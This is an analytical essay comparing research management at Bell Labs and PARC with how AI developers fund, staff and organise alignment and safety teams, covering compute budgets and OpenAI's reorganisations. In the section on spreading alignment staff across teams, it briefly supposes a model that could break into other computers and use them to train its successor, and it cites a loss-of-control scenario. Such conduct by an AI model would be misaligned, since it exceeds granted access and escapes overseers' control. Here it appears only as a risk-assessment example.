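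The semiconductor industry took a different approach, in which groups of companies jointly fund university research that would improve everyone's products without favouring any one company, and each member gets a royalty-free licence. Butler calls semiconductors the one industry in his study that had resolved the conflicts between companies, universities and government over such work. Sharing the bill removes much of the objection to helping rivals. Research on preventing accidents that would hurt every AI developer would similarly benefit all of them without favouring one.

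### The AI companies' money

No regulator guarantees that AI developers will recover their costs. Their money comes from investors who expect rapid growth and from customers who can switch to a competitor. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year, so a year's actual revenue will match it only if sales continue at that rate.

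Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, gives the fullest picture of one developer's finances. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its operations produced more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz considered that a slowdown, although sales growing at that rate would more than quadruple in a year.

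*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The spending for July to September was about 60 percent of the quarter's revenue. With no revenue, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover compute for a little over three years at the current rate, or about fifteen months if spending kept growing fourfold a year. The company's position is strong but depends on sales continuing to grow.

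Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion, roughly twenty years of spending at the third-quarter rate. Gan notes that the company buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts signed well before it uses the capacity. Anthropic warns investors that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. A fall in demand could help or hurt alignment research. The company could lend researchers the chips no customer wants at little cost, but if it were struggling to pay for its contracts, it might resell the capacity and dismiss the researchers.

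OpenAI has lost much more money. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Unlike Bell Labs, a laboratory in this position depends on investors remaining willing to cover its losses.

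Part of the growth in compute also has a limit. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the best-funded developers together probably used less than half. These developers can therefore grow faster than world supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new chips and data centres.

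AI companies face the competition, short product lives and demanding investors that accompanied the decline of corporate research elsewhere, yet they use most of their compute for things other than serving customers. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies do this because better models come from research, and a company that stops improving its models soon loses its customers. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its business will lose to its rivals unless AI comes to do the work of developing AI. Competition therefore protects capability research, but it protects alignment research only where that work also improves the product.

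Anthropic has some defence against impatient shareholders. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before its public offering, a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. The law also requires the directors to weigh Anthropic's stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI, against shareholders' financial interests. IBM's managers in the 1980s were not as free to disappoint investors. But Anthropic's founders would still have to pay for compute if sales fell.

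### Decades of funding and months of change

Bell Labs' income lasted for decades, as did the equipment in its industry. AI changes much faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

Development inside the companies is also speeding up. AP (2026), citing another METR study, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep information from other developers. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is therefore uncertain, and outsiders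 can check little of the reasoning behind it.

The pace of model releases changes what secure funding is worth to an alignment team. A five-year study of one model's faults would last many times longer than the model. Such a team may need less patience from its employer than Kelly's physicists did, and more compute at short notice. Important results could come quickly even at Bell Labs, where John Bardeen arrived in early 1946 and had made the first transistor with Walter Brattain by the end of 1947. But they could move quickly because the laboratory already had people, equipment and years of failed attempts to learn from. Some alignment questions, such as how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, also remain open from one model to the next, and a team that must justify itself at each release may never get far with them.

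### Alignment's share of the compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they divide their compute, and gives the company's own figures as an example. Safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. For the research and development that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12 percent.

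Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. It left out work that improves both safety and capability, which would exclude some of the alignment research most useful to the company. It also left out the compute used to run safety classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. Anthropic points out that safety experiments usually need much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute is a poor guide to the share of effort. A single week may also be unrepresentative, since a large training run would lower safety's share even if safety researchers had as much compute as before. The figures are self-reported for now, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

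If Anthropic spent $40 billion a year on compute, with 73 percent of it going to research and development and 6 percent of that going to safety, safety research would receive about $1.75 billion of compute a year. That is four times what the company spent on all its compute in 2023. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from different periods and some of the 73 percent goes to other internal uses, but it suggests that alignment research can be far better funded than it was a few years ago and still be a minor item in the company's budget.

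OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for alignment in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team working on this had never received anything close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

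Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of its total. The pledge covered 20 percent of OpenAI's 2023 compute, and the company's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If its stock of compute grew equally fast, it would be 27 times as large after three years, and the pledged amount would be about 0.7 percent of the total. The published percentages therefore measure different things, as the table shows.

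| Figure | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% for safety research | Compute used for AI research and development | One week in July 2026 |
| Anthropic, about 12% for safety research | The part of that work that AI carried out | The same week |
| Anthropic, at most 27% for paying customers | All compute spending | First half of 2026 |
| OpenAI, 20% pledged to alignment | Compute secured by mid-2023 | Four years from 2023 |

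A company that wants to give safety research more compute has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan compares these two options in a model of a single developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from watching released AI models. The other half grows with the square root of the compute they receive. Doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent therefore multiplies the rate of learning by ½ + ½√2, or about 1.2.

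If the extra compute comes from customers, their service gets worse now, but capability advances on schedule. If it comes from capability research, stronger models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs the period of danger at each stage. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to produce systems that outperform the best human experts. Halving the compute for capability research adds only 4.1 months, because progress depends on the square root of compute and the total stock of compute keeps growing.

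Gan finds that if capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of a developer's compute, taking compute from it harms customers less than taking compute that serves them, even if customers could eventually use everything that research had been using. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On Gan's reckoning, the compute should therefore come from capability research, assuming that nearly all of the 73 percent supports such research. The model's risk figures come from another group's worked example, in which development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in loss of control. Gan presents them as a scenario, not a forecast.

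The model includes a regulator that can enforce the division, and it represents competitors only by limiting any delay to 12 months. A developer acting alone would have to judge how much of its lead it could give up. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's prospectus makes fairly clear that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

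## Who chose the research: free scientists, central laboratories and product groups

Most of the staff at Bell Labs worked on problems that someone else had set, contrary to the popular picture of brilliant scientists choosing their own. A few scientists did choose their own, but their managers had already narrowed the range by deciding whom to hire.

### Freedom at Bell Labs

According to a 1998 profile in MIT Technology Review, about 1,300 of Bell Labs' roughly 24,000 staff, or 5 percent, worked in research. One group of about 140 researchers, well under 1 percent of the staff, did most of the long-range physics.

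Mervin Kelly, who directed research before he became president of Bell Labs, guided the small research staff mainly by choosing its members. During the Depression, when few companies or universities could afford to hire, Kelly travelled the country making offers to young scientists. William Shockley, then a physicist at MIT, had to accept or refuse on the spot (Gertner, 2026, *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*). Other recruits from those years later worked on the solar cell and the first communications satellite.

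Kelly expected the problems of post-war electronics to be too complex for physicists alone. He sometimes picked teams himself, including the group that invented the transistor, and mixed physicists with chemists, materials scientists and circuit engineers. He wanted people who would approach a problem differently and argue about it, but he let them choose their experiments from day to day. In his 1962 study of the transistor, Richard Nelson found that managers rarely ordered a scientist onto a project. A scientist who needed help had to persuade colleagues that the work deserved their time.

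Kelly was also willing to wait. More than two years passed between the formation of the semiconductor group and the first transistor. In *True Innovation*, a 2012 essay in the New York Times, Gertner writes that Kelly later asked an engineer for a plan to manufacture transistors in quantity, then left for Europe while the engineer worked on it.

Scientists at Bell Labs were much more often free to choose a method than to choose a problem. In the early 1950s, managers there assigned Morris Tanenbaum to find a better material for transistors than germanium, a rare metal, but did not tell him how to do it. After months of frustration, he drove back to the laboratory one evening in March 1955, without being told to, and tried a new way of attaching wires to a piece of silicon that his metallurgist colleagues had prepared. The result was a transistor that factories could make cheaply.

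The most open-ended work depended on what particular managers happened to value. John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, told Gertner that one could only speculate about why Kelly's generation invested so heavily in "the unknown". Telephone companies in other countries had many of the same engineering problems but did not pay mathematicians like Claude Shannon to develop general theories of communication.

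### Bob Taylor's laboratory at PARC

Robert Taylor came to PARC in 1970 after directing the US Defense Department's funding of computing research. He was a psychologist by training and wrote no important software. He recruited much of PARC's Computer Science Laboratory and later headed it. In *Dealers of Lightning* (1999), a history of PARC, the journalist Michael Hiltzik describes a laboratory of a few dozen people with almost no layers of management. The staff questioned job candidates at length. At a regular meeting, one researcher, called the dealer, presented an idea and set the rules for discussing it, and colleagues then tried to find flaws in it.

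Kelly had looked for a mixture of disciplines, because a telephone network needed everything from switching theory to cable sheathing that resisted marine worms. Taylor hired people who already shared his goal of giving each person an interactive computer connected to other people's computers. Because they agreed on what they were building, he seldom had to assign them problems. Their personal computer, network and laser printer were also each more useful with the other two, so a researcher who pursued something unrelated would have lost everyone else's help.

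This arrangement depended heavily on one manager, Taylor. He protected the laboratory from Xerox, but he quarrelled with PARC's other groups over money and with its director over his own conduct. He resigned in 1983, and many of the laboratory's best-known researchers followed him to Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker. Bell Labs, by contrast, kept its way of working long after Kelly retired in 1959.

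An alignment team is closer in size to Taylor's laboratory than to Bell Labs. It has perhaps a few dozen people, many of whom joined because they shared a goal, and they can leave together if the company stops supporting that goal.

### What freedom is worth

Histories of famous laboratories cannot separate the effect of freedom from the effect of hiring unusually able people. The economist Scott Stern faced the same difficulty in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), where he studied whether scientists accept lower pay for permission to pursue and publish their own research. The most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, so a simple comparison of jobs can hide the pay they give up for that freedom.

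In an invented example, a company that forbids publishing offers an outstanding biologist $100,000 and an average one $70,000. A company that allows publishing offers them $80,000 and $55,000. If the outstanding biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the average one takes the other, an economist who sees only their salaries will find that the biologist who can publish earns $10,000 more. But the outstanding biologist gave up $20,000 to be able to publish, and the average one would have had to give up $15,000.

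Stern avoided the problem by surveying biologists who had received several job offers at the end of their postdoctoral training, and comparing the offers each person received. Jobs that let scientists do and publish their own science paid roughly a quarter less. The pattern disappeared when he pooled the offers without accounting for who had received them. This is good evidence that scientists value freedom, though the jobs may have differed in other ways that mattered to them, such as security. It does not show that free scientists do better research.

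*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, measured the research itself, comparing two ways of funding academic biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, appointed scientists for five years, let them change direction, reviewed them leniently the first time and kept paying them for a while if it decided not to renew. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, gave shorter grants for specified projects and was less likely to renew after a failure.

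The three economists followed 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They compared each scientist's work before and after the appointment, and gave more weight to prize-winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the appointees. The appointees published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that attracted fewer citations than their least-cited work from before the appointment.

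A rise in both successes and failures is consistent with scientists taking more risks. But the institute picks people it considers exceptionally promising, and its judges may have noticed qualities that a publication record does not show. Appointees also received more money and prestige, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from patience.

Citations are a better measure of success in academic biology than in alignment research at a company, where a researcher may write a much-cited paper that does nothing for the next model, or find a serious fault that the company fixes without telling anyone. A five-year term also suits biology better, because the models that alignment researchers mainly study change every few months. Tolerance of failure seems easier to transfer. A company could let a researcher fail at three six-month projects in a row before asking for something useful.

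### Where a company puts its research

A company can keep its research in a central laboratory, which draws on the general budget and reports to top management, or spread it among the divisions that sell products. Arora, Belenzon and Rios (2011), in *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, studied 1,290 listed companies, 2,615 of their affiliates and nearly 595,000 patents. They measured decentralisation by whether a company assigned patents to the inventing unit or to headquarters, and by whether it had a central laboratory.

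Centralised research was more scientific, broader in scope and more influential on later technology. Companies with decentralised research spent less on research and development and got fewer patents per dollar, but their sales grew faster and investors valued them more highly. A manager could therefore use these results to justify centralising research for the sake of discoveries or decentralising it for the sake of growth.

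Nicholas Argyres and Brian Silverman had reached a similar result for discoveries at 71 large, research-intensive American corporations in *R&D, Organization Structure, and the Development of Corporate Technological Knowledge* (2004). Later inventors cited patents from companies with centralised research more often and across a wider range of technologies. The evidence that central laboratories drew on a wider range of earlier technology was mixed.

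All of these findings could reflect selection, because companies choose their structures for reasons that also affect their results. Arora and colleagues found that centralised research was more common in companies with complex technologies and a narrow range of businesses, and less common in those that relied on acquisitions. If a company buys five smaller firms in a year, its sales rise and it gains five research units in different places, even if decentralisation did nothing for growth. A company whose divisions all use the same technology has a good reason to study it centrally, and its patents would probably attract wide interest wherever its scientists worked.

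In an early draft, *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms’ R&D Productivity*, Knott and Vinokurova (2021) tried to deal with selection directly. They used directories of American industrial laboratories from 1975 to 1997 to identify which listed companies had a laboratory that reported to the corporation rather than to an operating division. They measured research productivity as the percentage by which a company's revenue rises when it spends 1 percent more on research and development and keeps its other inputs unchanged.

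In a simple comparison, companies with central laboratories had slightly higher research productivity two to four years later. Productivity here is the percentage increase in revenue from a 1 percent increase in research spending. The advantage disappeared when Knott and Vinokurova compared each company with itself over time, so something other than the laboratory probably explained it. When they matched companies of similar size, age, research spending and patenting, having a central laboratory lowered productivity by 0.004, about 3.5 percent of the average, which implies an average of roughly 0.114. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a 1 percent increase in research spending would bring in about $11.4 million a year without a central laboratory and $11.0 million with one.

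That is close to no effect, and matching can correct only for differences recorded in the data. Revenue a few years later is also a poor measure of work like Shannon's, and it excludes any benefit to other companies. The study is more useful as a warning against assuming that a central laboratory pays for itself.

In the directories, the share of research-performing listed companies with a central laboratory rose from about 15 percent in 1975 to 35 percent in 1995, even though companies were publishing fewer scientific papers over the same period. A company can keep a central laboratory and have it do less science, so an organisation chart is not enough to show whether an alignment team still does long-range research.

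Frontier developers sell a narrow range of products based on one very complex technology, so if they follow the pattern in these studies, they will centralise most research. The case for centralising is strongest for alignment methods that apply to every model a company trains, such as a way to detect deception. The group that builds a coding assistant is better placed to fix a fault in how that assistant handles passwords.

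### Bell Labs moves towards its business units

After the break-up of the telephone system, Bell Labs tried to keep a central laboratory while tying it more closely to products. From the early 1990s, about half of its researchers worked on joint projects with a business unit, according to MIT Technology Review. Either side could propose a project, such as a new switch. Both supplied staff, up to 50 people in all, and agreed on milestones and a timetable. Researchers sometimes moved to the business unit temporarily to help launch the product. "Breakthrough" projects got three times the usual staff and aimed to reach the market in half the normal three years.

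Managers also changed the subjects of research. The balance between physical science and software moved from about 80–20 to about 50–50. Robotics and superconductivity lost staff, while networking and speech recognition gained them. Managers became responsible for meeting the company's technical needs in their fields as well as for the quality of the science.

Some scientists adapted well. Alan Gelperin studied how slugs learn smells, hoping to find methods that computers could copy. He also used his knowledge of neural networks to help build an electronic nose that could tell broccoli from lettuce at a supermarket checkout. Tony Tyson mapped dark matter, and his work on image detectors contributed to a tool for finding faults in semiconductors. Tyson thought the tension between science and the company's needs was healthy.

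Morale at Bell Labs fell sharply in the early 1990s, and scores of experienced researchers quit. So many went to the University of California, Santa Barbara, that their former colleagues called the university "Bell Labs West". Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate who had once worked at the laboratory, understood why the company had made the changes but thought the country had lost something.

The profile judged the new arrangement a success, with some evidence. Nearly half the work in the 140-person physics laboratory still had a horizon of more than 20 years. In a study of influential papers in the physical sciences from 1990 to 1997, Bell Labs ranked first in the world with nearly 19,000 citations, and IBM was second with 13,020. But many of the Bell Labs papers probably came from projects begun under the old system. The company also did much worse afterwards than the profile expected. Lucent's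 business collapsed after 2000, and by 2008 its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, was withdrawing from basic physics altogether. Lack of money may explain that withdrawal better than joint projects do, but close ties to products did not protect the research when sales fell.

### OpenAI's alignment teams

OpenAI has reorganized its alignment and safety work repeatedly since 2023. It began with Superalignment, a team that looked much like a small central laboratory. The company announced the team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then have many copies of it do the research.

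The team's best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), had no immediate use in a product. People will someday have to supervise systems more capable than they are, and nobody can yet test directly how well that will work. As a substitute, the team trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker, smaller model of about GPT-2's ability. GPT-4 did better than the small model. With an extra technique that reinforced its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

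Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Some of its researchers joined other teams. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks to lead a group working on several of the same problems, including weak-to-strong training and automated alignment research. Part of the programme continued at a competitor, much as part of Taylor's did.

Later that month OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee that included its chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) misleadingly described it as a new team with the same charge as the old one. A committee that advises on safety decisions does not replace researchers who run experiments.

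OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader left. The team had studied how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and its leader, Joshua Achiam, had become "chief futurist". Achiam left in July.

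OpenAI's Mission Alignment team did very different work from Superalignment, although Gizmodo suggested it had been Superalignment's successor. According to Data Phoenix, Mission Alignment's job was to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, and to help keep the company's conduct consistent with it. Its closure matters for how OpenAI governs itself but is weak evidence about technical alignment research.

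The latest dispute concerns Preparedness, the team that assesses whether models could cause catastrophes. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both sides. OpenAI denied the report and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff are now responsible for separate subjects, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team.

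| Group at OpenAI | Period | Main work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Controlling AI far more capable than people | Leaders left; other teams took over some of the research |
| AGI Readiness | To October 2024 | Judging how prepared the company and the world were | Other teams absorbed it |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Explaining and upholding the company's mission | Seven staff moved to other teams |
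| Preparedness | From 2023 | Assessing catastrophic risks | Senior staff divide the work by subject; OpenAI denies disbanding the team |

Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member who chairs its safety committee, discussed the closures of Superalignment and AGI Readiness during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that, according to Kolter, other teams do some of the research that these two used to do. It is unclear how much of that research continues, or with how much compute.

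Kolter also said that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, and listed groups for guardrails, evaluations, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. Alignment is only one of these groups, which probably explains much of the difference between published counts of the company's safety researchers.

### Who decides in late 2026

OpenAI's safety teams now answer to the head of a combined research and safety organisation. WIRED reported in July 2026 that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had placed them under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment and became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Jain, who replaced him, initially as interim head, reported to Glaese. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research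 as head of safety exits*).

At Bell Labs, reporting to the head of research kept scientists at a distance from products. At an AI company, it may instead put a safety team close to product development, because the research organisation trains the models that the company sells. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical newsletter essay, points out that Glaese in turn reports to Chen. If a safety researcher wants to delay a model, the request goes up through executives whose main job is to make models better.

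The arrangement also has an advantage, since Glaese led alignment before the change and now has authority over some of the people who train models. An alignment researcher who reports to such an executive may get a training method changed sooner than one who has to ask from a separate department. The outcome depends on which of the two duties takes priority when they conflict, which can't be read from an organisation chart. The change was also still unsettled in August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites reporting by WIRED that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

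In 2024, Google DeepMind combined long-range and product work differently. That August, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan published *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of the work of a team studying severe risks from future systems. The team belonged to a larger organisation under Dragan that also included a group working to make the company's current Gemini models safe. Dragan could therefore move people between the two kinds of work, or protect one from the other. Anthropic has had separate research teams for alignment science and interpretability, and Leike has been one of the leaders of the alignment science team. Both companies may have reorganised since, and neither description shows who settles disagreements over priorities.

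Whoever grants compute can overrule a researcher's choice of problem. Shannon needed little more than an office and paper to develop information theory, so his managers had few occasions to refuse him anything. A researcher who wants to retrain a large model to see whether it becomes more deceptive needs thousands of chips that other teams also want. OpenAI let its Superalignment team choose its own problems but, Fortune (2024) reported, did not give the team the compute it had been promised. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July 2026 that compute had been one of his main concerns the year before. This suggests that the company makes its largest allocation decisions well above the safety teams.

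Some alignment researchers evidently choose their own problems. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. A simpler method had done better at detecting harmful requests, and the team said it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, which had been its favoured approach. The published account reads as though the researchers made this choice themselves, although a company that dictated projects from above could have reached the same decision.

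Researchers also have far more bargaining power than Shockley did in the Depression. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after people, and describes staff who helped turn OpenAI from opposing AI regulation to supporting some of it. OpenAI still dismissed three employees at the start of October, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Curi's examples concern company policy, and an employee who can embarrass a company over its political donations cannot necessarily get chips for an experiment. The people with the largest pay packages may not work on alignment.

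### Spreading alignment staff among other teams

In his memo, Mark Chen defended the July merger by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them much more often, which increased the demands on safety. If a separate team needs three months to study a model and the company releases a new one every two months, the team will always finish after the model has been replaced. Researchers who work with the people training the next model can notice a problem while there is still time to change the training.

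Working closely with a product team can also make research better. An alignment researcher who sits with the team learns how people use a model and which faults recur, and the team cannot treat safety as another department's job. Knott and Vinokurova suggest that central laboratories may add little to revenue because they have become "ivory towers", cut off from the rest of the company. They have no direct evidence for this explanation, but executives at several large companies had come to believe it by the late 1960s.

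The main drawback of spreading people across teams is that nobody may be responsible for problems that span teams. Constantin objects to the division of Preparedness for this reason, writing that "no single team now holds the whole picture". One specialist might judge a model's hacking skills tolerable, and another might judge its ability to improve AI systems tolerable, but a model with both could break into other computers and use them to train its successor. A head of safety over both specialists could catch this, but only with the time and staff to examine the two abilities together.

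Deadlines are another drawback of product teams, because they give researchers a strong reason to put whatever might delay the next release ahead of long-range questions. The finding that centralised research is broader and more scientific is consistent with this, although selection may explain part of it.

Safety staff spread across many product teams also have no budget of their own to defend. If a company takes chips from a safety team of 40, the team's leader can complain, or resign and say why. No single event marks the loss if the company instead moves two safety staff on each of 20 product teams to ordinary product work, and an outsider counting safety staff by their old job titles would miss it.

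Separation did not protect Superalignment, however. The team had famous leaders, a clear mission and a public promise of resources, but it did not control its compute, and it lasted less than a year. A central alignment team that has to ask for chips before each experiment may be little freer than a researcher on a product team whose manager supports the work.

As a compromise modeled on Bell Labs' joint projects, half of an alignment team could work on the next model for a fixed period and then return to a central group, while the other half kept its own compute and longer projects. Bell's researchers could go back when a product was ready because a new telephone switch took three years to develop and then stayed in service for a long time. An AI company has another model to release almost at once, and its managers will be tempted to keep the borrowed researchers to work on it.

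## Where the problems came from

Many of Bell Labs' best results began with someone in the telephone business who needed something to work. John Pierce, an engineer and manager there from 1936 to 1971, gave this as the reason for the laboratory's success: "Someone depended on them for something, and was anxious to get it." Applied pressure, meaning demand from people who need a working solution to a definite problem, can lead researchers to questions they would not otherwise have asked. It can also narrow what they study, and product deadlines can crowd out long-range research.

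### Problems from the telephone network

The telephone network had to work day and night in every climate, and each new part had to work with all the old ones. Voices faded over long distances, cables decayed and switches wore out. The network was also so large that a small improvement could be worth a great deal. Gilliam's *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* mentions a plastic cable covering that the laboratory's chemists invented. One executive liked to point out that it saved more than Bell Labs' whole research budget for the decade in which they worked on it.

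Managers expected even basic research to have some bearing on telephones, and no researcher could refuse a request for help from the engineers. Pierce's managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and then left him alone, which he hated. He learned from colleagues that they needed better tubes for a new kind of amplifier, so he worked on those. He later guessed that for every researcher who needs more freedom, ten need more help finding their way.

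Bell Labs relied on systems engineers as well as conversation. These engineers made up about a tenth of its staff, and their job was to know both the telephone system and the latest research. They tracked which parts wore out, what repairs cost and where a technical problem was holding up service. They took such problems to researchers and looked for places in the network where a new finding might be useful. Mervin Kelly chose them from research, development and telephone operations. Gilliam estimates that there were about as many of them as basic researchers.

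James Fisk, a later president of Bell Labs, explained why choosing problems well mattered so much. He estimated that of a thousand scientific problems, about a hundred would be interesting and only one or two would greatly reward both science and the company. If he was roughly right, a researcher who picked an interesting problem at random had a 1 or 2 percent chance of picking one that would greatly reward both.

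The mobile telephone shows what systems engineers did. In 1947 two Bell engineers, Doug Ring and Rae Young, proposed dividing a region into hexagonal cells, each with its own low-power antennas, so that distant cells could use the same radio channels. In a city with 99 channels, one large antenna can carry 99 calls at a time. If the city is divided into 30 cells, and each uses 33 channels that no neighbouring cell uses, the system can carry 30 × 33, or 990, calls at a time.

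Nobody developed the idea until 1966, when Bell expected the government to release more of the radio spectrum. Two systems engineers, Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter, then worked out what building such a system would involve. They had to decide how large a cell should be, how to split it when more customers joined, and how to pass a call to the next cell without the caller noticing. Large teams of development engineers came only afterwards, and drove thousands of miles in vans to measure radio signals.

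Gilliam relies heavily on the recollections of people who did well at Bell Labs, and doesn't compare it with similar laboratories that had no systems engineers. General Electric and DuPont don't provide that comparison, because they were also successful and had people in similar positions. The account is more convincing about how problems reached researchers than about how much having systems engineers contributed to the laboratory's success.

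### From a failed amplifier to the transistor

The political scientist Donald Stokes called research of this kind "use-inspired basic research" in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). He sorted research by whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researcher has a use in mind, because he thought it was a mistake to place all research on a single line from basic to applied. Niels Bohr studied the structure of the atom only to understand it, while Thomas Edison worked on electric lighting only for its use. Louis Pasteur had both aims, and founded much of microbiology while trying to stop wine from spoiling and animals from falling ill.

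The transistor is probably the best-known industrial example. The telephone system used vacuum tubes to amplify voices and relays (switches moved by electromagnets) to connect calls. Tubes ran hot, used a lot of power and burned out. Relays were slow and their contacts wore down. In the 1930s Kelly was already telling William Shockley that he wanted electronic switches with no moving parts.

In 1945 Shockley designed an amplifier made from a semiconductor, a material such as silicon or germanium that conducts electricity less well than a metal. He planned to put a metal plate close to a thin layer of semiconductor. A voltage on the plate would draw electric charges into the layer and let more current flow along it, so a weak signal on the plate would control a much stronger current. Shockley calculated that the effect would easily be large enough to amplify a signal, but his colleagues tried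 several versions and detected no such effect.

In 1946, John Bardeen suggested that the cause might be electrons trapped at the semiconductor's surface, in what physicists call surface states. These electrons would respond to the plate's voltage and shield the material beneath, so the current inside would hardly change. Bardeen calculated that this could happen even if the trapped electrons were few compared with the atoms at the surface.

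The group then largely put the amplifier aside, and its main interest became the existence and behaviour of surface states (Riordan and Hoddeson 1997). This basic physics research lasted well over a year. On 17 November 1947 Walter Brattain, following a suggestion by the chemist Robert Gibney, found that immersing the semiconductor in an electrolyte, a liquid that conducts electricity, overcame the blocking.

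Bardeen and Brattain immediately went back to building amplifiers. The liquid responded too slowly to carry a voice, so they tried metal contacts. On 16 December they pressed two strips of gold, about a hair's width apart, against a piece of germanium, and the device amplified a signal. It worked differently than Shockley had planned. One contact injected positive charges, called holes, into the germanium, and these increased the current through the other contact.

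In his Nobel lecture, Bardeen (1956) said that nobody had anticipated the transistor's principle when the programme began, and that the group had found it during basic research on surfaces. He also credited Shockley's failed design with directing the group towards surfaces. Brinkman, Haggan and Troutman (1997) go further in *A History of the Invention of the Transistor* and call the transistor a discovery, not an invention. However, Bardeen and Brattain recognised what they had found because they were looking for an amplifier.

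Bell's rivals at Purdue University had studied germanium for wartime radar and knew the material as well as anyone. Ralph Bray, a physicist there, had even measured an odd drop in resistance but did not realise that injected charges caused it. In *Why Was the Transistor Invented at Bell Laboratories and Not at Purdue*, Bray (1997) describes the transistor as the result of Bell's determined effort to make a solid-state amplifier, and also as an accident that came from trying to rescue Shockley's design. Purdue had similar material and some of the same evidence, but nobody there was trying to replace a vacuum tube. Bell also had more people and money, so the comparison is only suggestive.

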